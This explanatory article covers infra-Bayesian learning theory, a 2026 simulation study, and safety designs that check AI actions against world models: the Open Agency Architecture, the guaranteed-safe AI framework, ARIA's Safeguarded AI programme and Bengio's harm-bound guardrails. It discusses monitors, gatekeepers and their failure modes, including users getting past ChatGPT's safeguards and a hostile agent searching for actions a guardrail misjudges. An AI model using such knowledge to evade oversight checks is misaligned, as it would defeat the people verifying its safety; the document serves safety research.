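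Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found an efficient learner for the case where the arms and the outcomes each fill a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations. The running time is polynomial in the problem's size and the number of rounds N, and the regret is still of order √N up to logarithmic factors. They had a bound of order N^(2/3), which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved to √N when they gave it their notes.

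This learner starts by assuming that nature has almost no options and adds more as it sees them, whereas IUCB starts with every hypothesis and rules them out. The learner represents nature's options as an ellipsoid, which it enlarges when an arm's average outcome falls too far outside. Assuming that nature has few options makes every arm's guarantee look better than it is, so the learner is usefully optimistic, like IUCB. The learner never discovers options that nature doesn't use, but this doesn't increase its regret.

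Small changes to this case make the problem NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. One such change is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes. Then even a planner that knows the true hypothesis can't, in general, efficiently find the arm with the best guarantee. This is discouraging because a finite list of outcomes is one of the most natural ways to describe a decision problem. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a class in which learning is hard even when planning is easy.

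## A first implementation and its simulations, 2026

Hardness results describe how running time grows with problem size, so they don't rule out running an infra-Bayesian agent on a small problem. In May 2026, Manish Aryal, thirteen co-authors and their mentor, Paul Rapoport, published what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* presents the agent and four tests, mostly on machines with two levers. Finding the Frame (2026), a workshop on the conceptual foundations of reinforcement learning, accepted the paper for its August meeting.

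### Storing only the corners

A credal set usually has infinitely many members, so a program can't list them all. But the expected reward of a fixed plan varies linearly across the set, so its smallest value occurs at a corner. With Ellsberg's unknown urn, for example, only the two extreme chances of red determined a bet's worth. The program therefore stores only the corners, each with the scale and constant that the infra-Bayesian update rule requires. It also drops any member whose value can never be the lowest, such as one that matches another except for a larger constant.

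Only the corners need updating, because the update rule does not rescale each member separately and so creates no new corners. Suppose an observation has probability 0.4 under one corner, 0.6 under another, and 0.5 under a third member, their average. After the observation, these probabilities become the members' scales, so the third member is still halfway between the other two.

The program combines hypotheses in two ways. A *classical mixture* averages them with prior weights, as a Bayesian would. A *Knightian mixture* puts them into one set without weights, and the agent values each policy by the hypothesis in the set that is worst for it. In every round, the agent computes the lower expectation of each policy on a finite list that includes randomised ones. It then draws an action from the policy with the highest lower expectation and updates the stored corners.

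The first test checks the code. If the set has only one member and all the uncertainty is in the prior weights, the infra-Bayesian rules should reduce to Bayes' rule. Aryal and colleagues ran their agent alongside an ordinary Bayesian one on four machines, with the same hypotheses, uniform prior and random seeds. The two agents made identical choices and had identical regret.

### Odds known only to within a range

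In the second test, the first lever gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities may change at every pull, and the agent doesn't know how. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the worst cases, 0.3 and 0.4, and always pulls the second lever.

Each Bayesian agent in this test is certain that the true odds are at one corner of the permitted range. An agent certain of 0.7 for the first lever and 0.4 for the second always pulls the first, and if the true odds are 0.3 and 0.8, it loses 0.5 a pull compared with someone who knew them. The infra-Bayesian agent loses at most 0.3 a pull, when the true odds are 0.7 and 0.4. The paper's claim of lower worst-case regret in this test is based on this comparison.

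Few Bayesians would start out certain of a single corner. The second lever is better at three of the four corners, and also under a uniform prior over the whole range, which gives the levers average rewards of 0.5 and 0.6. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would make the same choice as their agent. They claim that a Bayesian's choice depends on a prior that the ranges don't supply. This is true, but here most natural priors lead to the second lever.

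They also acknowledge that neither agent learns anything in this test. The infra-Bayesian agent would stay with the second lever even if the first kept paying more, because whoever sets the odds might be making the first lever look attractive, planning to lower its odds once the agent switches.

The agent maximises its worst-case reward, but the test scores it on worst-case regret. A player who pulled the first lever with probability 3/8 would have a regret of at most about 0.19 a pull, provided that whoever sets the odds can't foresee the random choice, but that player's guaranteed reward would drop from 0.4 to about 0.36. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, prefer regret as the target because nature, if it may choose any environment, can choose one in which every reward is zero. Worst-case reward then gives the agent no guidance.

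### Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor

The third test is a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor reads the agent's policy and is right with probability α, which ranges from 0.5 to 1. An agent that always takes only the opaque box finds it full with probability α, so its expected reward is 10α. An agent that always takes both boxes finds the opaque one full with probability 1 − α, so its expected reward is 10(1 − α) + 1. With a 90% accurate predictor, these rewards are $9 and $2. They are equal at α = 0.55. In the simulations, the infra-Bayesian agent chose optimally, taking one box when α was above 0.55 and both when it was below.

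The agent succeeds because it compares whole policies and allows the contents of the box to depend on the policy. Maximin plays no part in this result, since the agent knows all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so there is nothing to learn and no Knightian uncertainty. Any planner using the same formula would do as well. The authors report that the same method also finds the best policy in some related games, a few of which require the agent to randomise.

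Despite the paper's title, this test includes no classical reinforcement learning agent. Theory suggests that many would do badly. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) proved that a learner that chooses actions by their estimated values can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, one that chooses only actions that are optimal given that the agent follows it. Always taking one box is not ratifiable here. Under that policy, the opaque box is full with probability α whatever the agent does on a particular occasion, so taking both boxes would bring $1 more. The same reasoning rules out any policy except always taking both boxes. If such a learner settles, it therefore earns $2 a round on average instead of $9 when the predictor is 90% accurate. Bell and colleagues also found that in some other problems a ratifiable policy exists but the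 learner normally can't converge to it, so it never settles.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), basic learning agents facing a version of Newcomb's problem learned the choice with the highest expected utility. Success in such problems depends largely on whether the predictor responds to each action or only to the policy. If it guesses each action correctly nine times in ten, a learner usually gets $10 after taking one box and $1 after taking two, so it can learn to take one box from those payouts alone. But if the predictor responds only to the policy, as in the 2026 test, the payouts mislead the learner.

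### A lever that sometimes costs 1,000

The fourth test is the main evidence for the claim in the paper's title. One lever pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, each pull of the better-paying lever also has a small chance of causing a catastrophe, a reward of −1,000. The authors call this a trap, although the agent can carry on normally afterwards.

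The paper doesn't state the chance of a catastrophe or the number of pulls in a run, but its results imply a 1% chance and 100 pulls. At 1%, the dangerous lever is worth 0.7 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.3 per pull, which is 9.6 less than the other lever. The lowest median regret in risky worlds is exactly 9.6, the regret from one such pull. The highest regret is 960 in risky worlds and 40 in safe ones, where pulling the worse lever loses 0.4. Both equal the regret from pulling the worse lever 100 times.

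The infra-Bayesian agent puts the safe and risky possibilities in one unweighted set. Within each, it gives even odds to the two ways the levers could be arranged. The Bayesian agents use the same hypotheses but start with a probability of either 99% or 1% that the world is risky. Some are *greedy*, meaning they always take the action with the highest expected immediate reward, and others use Thompson sampling. Regret is measured against a player who knows everything about the world.

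| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior on risk | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
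| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent and the greedy Bayesian with the 99% prior get identical results in risky worlds. Both treat the lever that pays more often as the dangerous one, so they leave a lever that pays and stay with one that doesn't. Most of these agents find the safer lever after a mistake or two.

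The greedy Bayesian with the 1% prior instead finds the better-paying lever and keeps pulling it until a catastrophe proves that the world is risky, then switches for good. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 pulls is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, close to the 65% in the table. In the remaining runs no catastrophe occurs, so the agent never learns of the danger and has the maximum expected regret of 960. Thompson sampling barely helps, because an agent that thinks the world is unlikely to be risky rarely acts on the hypothesis that it is.

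When most worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution makes it give up 0.4 on nearly every pull, and its median regret is about 100 times the greedy Bayesian's. Comparing medians slightly favors the Bayesian, because its disastrous runs are too rare to affect even the 95th percentile. Its regret in a risky world averages about 600, and if one world in a hundred is risky, its overall average is about 7, compared with about 39 for the infra-Bayesian agent. The Bayesian still does clearly better on average, but it has a small chance of catastrophe that the infra-Bayesian agent almost entirely avoids.

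### How small the prior on risk has to be

The large difference in the table, 609.6 against 9.6, comes from a Bayesian that assigns 1% probability to something that is true 99% of the time. The simulations include no prior between 1% and 99%, but we can calculate how a Bayesian with such a prior would act. Let q be its current probability that the world is risky. Once it knows which lever pays more often, that lever is worth 0.7 − 10q and the other is worth 0.3. A greedy Bayesian therefore avoids the dangerous lever when 0.7 − 10q < 0.3, or when q is above 0.04.

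A Bayesian who thought risky and safe worlds equally likely would value the dangerous lever at −4.3 and behave just as cautiously as the infra-Bayesian agent, as would one who gave risky worlds a prior of 10%. A prior of 5% is less secure, because the dangerous lever is slightly more likely to pay nothing in a safe world, so several pulls that paid nothing would bring q below the threshold. A Bayesian that planned all 100 pulls in advance would need a slightly higher prior, about 6%, to be cautious, because it could limit its losses by switching after the first catastrophe, which makes a gamble on the dangerous lever more attractive.

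The simulations show that a Bayesian agent can do very badly if it is wrongly confident that the world is safe, but not that Bayesian agents in general are worse than infra-Bayesian ones at avoiding catastrophe. A designer who has no idea how likely the danger is, and so assigns it 50%, gets the cautious behaviour without credal sets.

The greedy Bayesian's threshold depends on the payoffs, though, and the infra-Bayesian agent has no threshold. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe were 0.05% a pull instead of 1%. The dangerous lever would then be worth 0.2 in a risky world, only 0.1 less than the other lever. A greedy Bayesian would avoid it only if q were above 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent would still avoid it in every world, earning 0.4 less a pull in the safe worlds and 0.1 more in the risky ones. This is the familiar objection to worst-case planning, and the answer is again to divide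 the possibilities differently. If the safe and risky worlds were separate laws with prior weights, the infra-Bayesian agent would become the Bayesian one.

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, for a finite set of environments, a known reward function and a fixed number of rounds, the best worst-case reward an agent can guarantee equals the expected reward of a Bayesian who holds the worst possible prior. The maximin policy is one of the best responses to that prior. In the fourth test, the worst prior is certainty that the world is risky, which is why a 99% prior on that world reproduced the infra-Bayesian results.

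This doesn't make the infra-Bayesian agent redundant, even on such small problems. The worst prior depends on the rewards, so it isn't an estimate of anything, and a designer would have to work it out again whenever the rewards changed. It may also leave the Bayesian indifferent between the maximin policy and riskier ones. In the urn example, the maximin player tosses a coin to choose the colour, but a Bayesian with the worst prior has no reason to. Still, in Kleine Buening and colleagues' experiments, policies designed for the worst prior were more robust than those designed for a uniform one.

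### What the tests leave out

Aryal and colleagues present their agent as a response to non-realizability, but the problem in their fourth test is realizable. Every Bayesian agent includes the true world among its hypotheses, and even the one that does badly gives a risky world a weight of 1%, which is a grain of truth. That agent's beliefs about the dangerous lever become correct after one catastrophe, but by then it has lost 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent depends just as much on somebody having thought of the danger. If the designer left the risky worlds out of its set, it would pull the higher-reward lever too.

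The second test involves Bayesians whose priors exclude the truth, but only because each one considers a single pair of odds. None of the four tests puts a Bayesian with a broad, sensible prior in a world that the prior omits. That comparison would bear most directly on Kosoy and Appel's argument.

The authors also note that the agent handles only finite sets of outcomes and small numbers of hypotheses, and that the problems have no states, so its actions don't change the situation it faces next. The theory in *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* already covers multi-step problems in which credal sets govern how one state leads to the next, and it includes an algorithm for computing the best policy over a finite number of steps. The remaining task is to make such methods work with many states and with learned approximations such as neural networks.

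The paper also notes that the agent's regret is linear, meaning that it can grow by the same amount with every pull. In a safe version of the fourth test, it would grow by 0.4 a pull forever. This is consistent with the √N bounds for Kosoy's learners, which measure regret against the law's best guarantee. With safe and risky worlds in one set, that guarantee is at most 0.3 a pull, which is what the agent gets once it has found the lower-reward lever. By that measure, it has almost no regret. The 39.6 in the table comes from comparing it with an agent that knows the world is safe.

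## Credal world models for guaranteed-safe AI, 2022 to 2026

Credal sets can make an AI system safer even if the system never reasons with them. Engineers can describe the world with a credal set, then check the system's proposed actions against that description. In December 2022 David Dalrymple, a software engineer known online as davidad, based a safety plan on this idea and called it the Open Agency Architecture.

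### The Open Agency Architecture

Dalrymple's plan separates the AI that proposes actions from the model used to judge them. People and near-human-level AI systems would together write a formal model of the relevant parts of the world, along with a list of outcomes to avoid. Developers would train an agent inside the model, prove that it very probably avoids those outcomes, and then let it act in the real world for a limited time. Kolly and Segerie, who explained the plan in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023) after discussions with Dalrymple, expected the model to be a collection of competing scientific theories at many scales, which people would check line by line.

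The plan assumes that such a model can be accurate enough for proofs about it to hold in reality. Dalrymple thought building one would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. The plan also assumes that a modest list of rules can prevent catastrophe without capturing everything people value. Dalrymple's example was that you can protect someone's hearing by keeping sound below 80 decibels, even if you know nothing about music.

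Infra-Bayesianism applies to the world model. Experts often hold rival theories, and nobody has a good way to assign a probability to each. A credal set can include all of them without weights. Kolly and Segerie mention financial markets, where a standard pricing formula may work well until a crash to which nobody could have assigned a probability. They add that the method helps only with "known unknowns", not with facts that nobody has considered.

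Dalrymple borrowed only part of Kosoy and Appel's theory. In the plan, an "infra-Bayesian" model is mainly one in which each action leads to a credal set of distributions over next states instead of a single distribution. Dalrymple left out infra-Bayesian physicalism, expecting agents based on it to break conservative safety rules. The plan doesn't use the regret theorems either, since people write the model before the agent acts.

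Kolly and Segerie knew of no infra-Bayesian simulation of any size, and reported Kosoy's estimate that only three people fully understood the theory. The plan's roadmap proposed a toy "infra-Bayesian Super Mario" as an early test. About two years later, nobody had published one. One of the two authors gave the lack of prototypes as the main reason for not recommending such plans to policymakers. A commenter who had studied the theory under Kosoy for half a year couldn't guess what the game was meant to be, and said that Kosoy couldn't either.

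### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) turned the approach into a general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper's premise is that testing can find dangerous behaviour but can't rule it out. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got round its safeguards within a day.

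A *guaranteed safe* system has three components besides the AI. The *world model* describes how the AI's actions affect the world. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a proof, or at least a numerical bound, showing how well the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model.

In the formal definition, a world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. The set may be a credal set, but it may also contain a single distribution, so an ordinary Bayesian model qualifies too. The specification gives each combination of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the highest probability of harm that the model allows, and the verifier computes or estimates that number.

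The framework uses larger sets mainly to model people. An accurate model of human behaviour would be about as complex as a generally intelligent AI, and auditors could hardly read it. A model can instead specify a range of actions each person might take, and the verifier must then show that the AI meets the specification whichever of those actions they take. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Kosoy's work here, among several sources from mathematics, computer science and robotics.

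### A certificate for a 1% limit

Suppose an AI that manages a power grid proposes to switch off a line tonight for repairs. This will cause a blackout if the backup line fails while demand is high. The backup line fails on 2% of nights, independently of demand. The probability q of high demand depends on how people react to a change in prices, and the engineers know only that it is between 0.1 and 0.6. The specification allows an action if its probability of causing a blackout is at most 1% under every distribution in the set.

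The probability of a blackout is 0.02 × q. Its highest value in the set is 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012, or 1.2%, so the verifier refuses the action. An engineer who used the interval's midpoint, 0.35, would get 0.7% and allow it.

The calculation also shows what would change the verdict. The action passes if q is at most 0.5, so a better forecast of the upper end is useful, while one that only raised the lower end would make no difference. If new data narrow the range to between 0.1 and 0.4, the certificate is a single line:

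P(blackout) = 0.02 × q ≤ 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008 ≤ 0.01.

Anyone can check this line without trusting the person or AI that found it. Real certificates are far longer, but the programme that grew out of Dalrymple's plan also relies on proofs being easier to check than to find.

Treating the two risks as independent is itself an assumption. Hot weather, for instance, might both raise demand and overheat the backup line. If the engineers don't know how the two risks are related, the set must include every joint distribution with the right marginal probabilities, as in Walley's example of the two coin tosses. In the worst case, the backup line fails only on nights of high demand, and the probability of a blackout is 2%.

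| What the engineers assume | Probability of a blackout | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.35, independent | 0.7% | allowed |
| q from 0.1 to 0.6, independent | 0.2% to 1.2% | refused |
| q from 0.1 to 0.4, independent | 0.2% to 0.8% | allowed |
| q from 0.1 to 0.4, any relationship | 0% to 2% | refused |

Limiting the risk of each action also doesn't limit the total risk. If the AI repairs lines on ten nights and each repair has a 0.8% chance of causing a blackout, the chance of at least one blackout is 1 − 0.992¹⁰, or about 7.7%. This is a good reason for the specification to cover a whole policy over a stated period.

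The rule is less pessimistic than maximin because it applies the worst case only to harm. Among the actions that pass, the AI may choose the one with the best expected performance. This avoids much of the performance loss that caution caused in the 2026 simulations, although a set that is too wide will still block useful actions.

### What ARIA asked for

Dalrymple took these ideas to ARIA, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, as director of its Safeguarded AI programme. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, describes a "gatekeeper" that would let AI systems operate only within proven safety limits. One sample specification requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

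The thesis called for a modelling language that handles Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty "within one monad". A monad here is a rule for chaining uncertain steps so that the result has the same form as each step. For ordinary probabilities, the rule multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds the results for paths that reach the same outcome. For credal sets, it must also allow for every distribution in the set at each step.

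A footnote gives three examples of suitable monads: one that uses ordinary convex sets of distributions, one from theoretical computer science, and the "homogeneous ultracontributions" of Kosoy and Appel's paper on infra-Bayesian physicalism. According to an appendix, researchers discovered the last two independently and they are much the same. It leaves open whether they can be unified.

In both of these, the probabilities in a distribution may add up to less than 1. The missing probability can represent a process that never finishes, much as it represents a contradiction in Gelb's treatment of Newcomb's problem. If a distribution is in the set, so is every distribution made by lowering its probabilities. Such a set can therefore put an upper limit on an event's probability but no lower limit above zero, and a harm bound needs only the upper limit.

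Participants at a December 2023 workshop raised the problem that these monads aren't commutative, so the order of two steps matters even when neither uses the other's result. Suppose one step is a fair coin toss and the other is nature freely choosing heads or tails. If nature chooses first, the two match with probability ½. If the coin is tossed first, nature can see the result and match it every time, or never. A modeller who wants to run models of a power grid and a weather system side by side therefore has to decide which can react to which.

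ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the call for proposals for the theory part of the programme, described credal sets as "an elegant baseline" for combining the two kinds of uncertainty and welcomed work on imprecise probability. It defined a system as correct if, under every model in a class, its probability of causing harm stays within a limit set by society, which is the rule in the example above. ARIA therefore required bounds to hold across a set of models but let the researchers it funded choose the mathematics.

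Those researchers were to produce a dissertation-length definition of the languages for world models, specifications and proofs. Dalrymple hoped it would do for uncertain knowledge what the relational model of 1970 did for databases. ARIA funded Ohad Kammar's project on the "core representation" at the University of Edinburgh and Fabio Zanasi's project on diagrams for reasoning about probabilistic processes at University College London.

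The definition was still a goal two years later. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis, published in May 2026, repeats the demand for a framework that covers both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. It lists imprecise probabilistic models among the systems that the programme hopes to verify, but it does not name infra-Bayesianism. Infra-Bayesianism influenced the programme's founding documents and was one of the candidates for its semantics, but ARIA has not adopted it.

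### Whether the model covers the world

The certificate for the repair is a proof about the engineers' model. Suppose the repair crew, working near the backup line, has a 1% chance of accidentally cutting it, which the model leaves out. The true chance that the backup line goes down is then about 3%. If q is 0.4, the probability of a blackout is about 1.2%, even though every step of the certificate is still mathematically valid.

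Such gaps have mattered in practice. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs took for granted. However, Ammann cites a US defence programme in which verified components, including an operating system's core, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, one of them a manned helicopter. A proof can be very valuable when its assumptions are few and close to the truth, but a city is much harder to model than a computer chip.

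Sets help with part of the problem. If the engineers had allowed the backup line's failure rate to be anywhere from 2% to 3%, the verifier would have rejected the repair, even though nobody had thought of the crew. A wide enough interval covers causes that no one has listed, as long as they act through a quantity in the model. This is why Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to overestimate the range of possible effects where feasible. The regret theorems similarly assume that at least one law in the class is true. In both cases, somebody has to judge that the set is wide enough.

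Dalrymple and colleagues first reply to the objection by suggesting that a world model can include uncertainty about itself. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 99% over ten steps but 37% over a thousand. The formula is correct, but using it requires a value for ε, and nobody can reliably estimate the probability that a model has left out something important.

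Another reply is that an AI could cause a catastrophe only by carrying out complicated plans reliably, so if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This seems only partly right. An AI planning a theft needs an accurate model of one route into the building, but a verifier needs a model that covers every route the AI might take. The AI's own model may also be one that no human can read, and those who make this reply concede that interpretability and accuracy may conflict. The argument is even weaker for accidents, because an AI can cause one without understanding anything.

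They also argue that the objection applies to every safety strategy, since all of them make assumptions about the world and a world model merely makes those assumptions explicit. This is an advantage, because regulators and outside experts can dispute explicit assumptions. Unlike a proof, though, road tests expose a self-driving car to things that nobody thought to list. Dalrymple and colleagues note that road tests have a weakness too, since drivers may start to behave differently around such cars once they are used to them. They recommend using both methods, which fail in different ways.

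The most practical reply is to monitor the system while it runs. In the example, the certificate assumes that q is never above 0.4. If demand were high on 14 of the first 20 nights, which has a probability below 1% under every distribution in the set, a monitor could withdraw permission for further repairs. The system then needs a backup controller that can bring it to a safe state, because simply switching a system off can be dangerous, as with a self-driving car in traffic. Granting permission for short periods also helps, since a proof about the next hour needs to assume less than a proof about the next year. But monitoring works only for errors that show up in the data before they do damage, and the careless repair crew might cause a blackout before the data show any sign of a problem.

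Dalrymple and colleagues also consider a model built up from the laws of physics, which are extremely reliable under ordinary conditions. They point out that even a perfect physical model would be insufficient. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that no one can deduce from physics, so engineers would have to estimate those facts from data and allow for both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty.

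Other critics doubt that a sufficient model is feasible. A reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's article thought it very implausible that such a model would be as easy to build as the Large Hadron Collider, and doubted that the method could prove even a robot factory safe. The reviewer recommended first building small prototypes that test the hardest steps. Ammann accepts the objection's central point, writing that as proofs become easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Part of the programme therefore develops tools that help people inspect those assumptions, for instance by showing them counterexamples and edge cases.

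### The programme in late 2026

ARIA has changed its plans twice since the launch. The original plan included a large machine-learning project to train AI systems to build world models and find proofs, which ARIA cancelled in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire these skills without the programme's help. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this project into the open-source toolkit for writing models and checking proofs.

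In the second change, ARIA dropped a planned funding round for physical systems such as power grids and made cybersecurity the main focus instead, according to *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page as it stood in early December 2026. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, took over as director. Ammann says that an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

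Work on the toolkit continues, and the £59 million programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects testing whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their targets include systems for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. The earlier application projects are running to their scheduled end. Researchers on one of them, about pharmaceutical supply chains, have interviewed more than 80 professionals and built a library of mathematical models of their processes. These results are preparatory, and ARIA still describes demonstrating quantitative guarantees in critical systems as future work.

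The move to cybersecurity makes credal sets less urgent. A proof that a firewall never lets a forged message through must hold for every message an attacker could send, so it needs no probabilities for the attacker's behaviour. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration in late 2025 was a verified firewall for connections between parts of critical infrastructure. Intervals like the one for q are needed when a system's safety depends on weather, patients or customers, and Ammann plans to move towards such systems as the tools mature.

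## Bayesian harm bounds in Scientist AI, and what a missing truth does to them

In the plan behind ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, people write the world model with help from AI and can use credal sets for the parts they can't predict. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the guaranteed-safe framework, would rather have a machine learn the world model from data. The machine would hold a Bayesian posterior over *theories*, Bengio's word for hypotheses about how the world works. It would have no goals and take no actions of its own. When another system proposed an action, the machine would estimate the probability of harm, and a simple program would block the action if the estimate was too high.

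### A robot and two doors

Bengio (2023), in *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, explained the idea with a robot facing two doors. Two equally likely theories fit everything it has seen. Under the first, people die if the robot goes left, and it gets cake if it goes right. Under the second, it gets cake on the left and nothing happens on the right. Ordinary training may settle on either theory. There is a one in four chance that it settles on the second while the first is true, in which case the robot goes left and people die. A robot that weighs both theories gives the left door a 50% chance of killing people, so it goes right.

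The simplest guardrail of this kind averages the theories' harm probabilities, weighted by the posterior, and blocks any action whose average is above a limit. Bengio saw two problems with it. If the correct theory is the only one that predicts a disaster, the average can still be below the limit. And the neural network that searches for theories may never find the correct one. Bengio proposed a weaker guarantee for the second problem. If the system considers every theory that people have written down and allows an action, then at least "no human would find that particular action outrageously dangerous". The action could still be very dangerous if nobody had foreseen the danger.

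### The 2024 theorems

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) addressed the first problem in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One unknown member has the correct theory. The others may outvote that member, but the highest harm probability given by anyone on the committee is at least as high as the correct one. Theories in a real posterior are not equally plausible, so the difficulty is deciding which ones to include.

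Apart from mild technical conditions, the first theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It also assumes that there are finitely or countably many theories, and that no two of them are the same probability distribution. Finally, it assumes realizability, meaning that the true distribution is one of the theories and has positive prior weight.

Under these assumptions, the posterior weight of the true theory converges to 1 with probability 1, so after some number of observations N, the true theory always has the highest weight. From then on, if the guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability, that theory's harm probability is an upper bound on the true harm probability. To prove this, let w and h be the weight and harm probability of the true theory, and w′ and h′ those of the chosen one. The selection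 rule gives w′h′ ≥ wh. Since w is the highest weight, wh′ ≥ w′h′. So wh′ ≥ wh, and h′ ≥ h.

The theorem doesn't give N, and nobody can tell from the data whether N has passed. With each observation, the log odds of the true theory against a rival grow on average by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. If the divergence is 0.01 and the rival starts with a million times the prior weight, the true theory needs about 1,400 observations to catch up.

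The second theorem covers the realistic case, in which each observation can depend on everything before it, including an agent's actions. A theory here is a distribution over infinite sequences of observations, and two theories may be identical. The list of theories must still be countable, and the true theory must still have a positive prior weight, p.

The proof relies on the fact that the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior weight never rises on average. On the two-lever machine with even prior odds, for example, the reciprocal starts at 2. If the machine is generous, a pull of the left lever pays with probability 0.8. A payout raises the weight to 0.8 and lowers the reciprocal to 1.25, while a failure lowers the weight to 0.2 and raises the reciprocal to 5. The average is 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 5 = 2, the same as before the pull.

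A positive quantity that never rises on average is unlikely to climb far above its starting value. For any small δ, the probability is therefore at least 1 − δ that the true theory's weight never falls below δ × p. With δ = 0.1, the weight of "generous" has at least a 90% chance of staying above 0.05 forever. (The actual chance that it ever falls lower is only 1 in 64.)

Now choose a number α smaller than δ × p and rank the theories by posterior weight. Keep each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is always among those kept, so at every time and for every possible action,

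true harm probability ≤ the highest harm probability that any kept theory gives.

Because the inequality covers every action at once, it holds even if a hostile agent searches for the action that the guardrail judges worst.

The guardrail is nearly a credal rule. The highest harm probability in a finite set of theories is also the highest in its convex hull, so the guardrail uses the upper expectation of a credal set. The posterior determines which theories are in the set, and after that their weights don't matter. An infra-Bayesian law holds if the truth lies anywhere inside its set, whereas the theorem requires the truth to be one of the listed theories. If it isn't, p is zero, so no α is small enough and the theorem guarantees nothing.

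Even when the truth is on the list, the designer has to choose α without knowing p, and a low guess makes the guardrail over-cautious. Bengio and colleagues measured this on a ten-armed bandit that explodes, ending the game, when a reward is too high. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden pattern determines which of them raise its average reward. The theories are the 1,024 possible patterns, with equal prior weights. With α near 0, the guardrail blocked almost every arm, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With α near 1, it blocked almost nothing and explosions were frequent. Values in between performed much like simple averaging. The theorem gives no guarantee for this bandit once α exceeds 1/1,024, so it covers only very cautious settings. Bengio and colleagues list over-caution as an open problem, since some simple theories that classify safe actions as harmful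 may fit any amount of data.

The true pattern is always one of the 1,024, so this experiment, like most of the 2026 infra-Bayesian simulations, doesn't show what happens when the truth is missing.

### A repair and a missing theory

Suppose an AI proposes to switch off a power line for repairs, and the limit on the probability of a blackout is 1%. One theory of the grid has a posterior weight of 0.9 and gives a 0.1% chance of a blackout. The other has a weight of 0.1 and gives 2%. A guardrail that averages them gets 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29% and allows the repair. If α is at most 0.1, the worst plausible value is 2%, so the 2024 rule blocks the repair. The rule for independent data also gives 2%, because 0.1 × 2% is larger than 0.9 × 0.1%.

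Now suppose the backup line has a fault that nobody has thought of, so neither theory is true and the real chance of a blackout is 30%. Engineers who distrusted both theories might have used a credal set that allows any probability up to 50%.

| True chance of a blackout | Average (0.29%) | Worst plausible theory (2%) | Credal set (up to 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, the first theory | holds | holds | holds |
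| 2%, the second theory | fails | holds | holds |
| 1%, an omitted theory | fails | holds | holds |
| 30%, an omitted theory | fails | fails | holds |
| Verdict on the repair at a 1% limit | allowed | refused | refused |

Using the worst plausible theory protects against omissions from the list unless the truth is more dangerous than every theory on it. In the 30% case, the rule still refuses the repair, but only by luck, since it would have allowed the repair with a limit of 5%.

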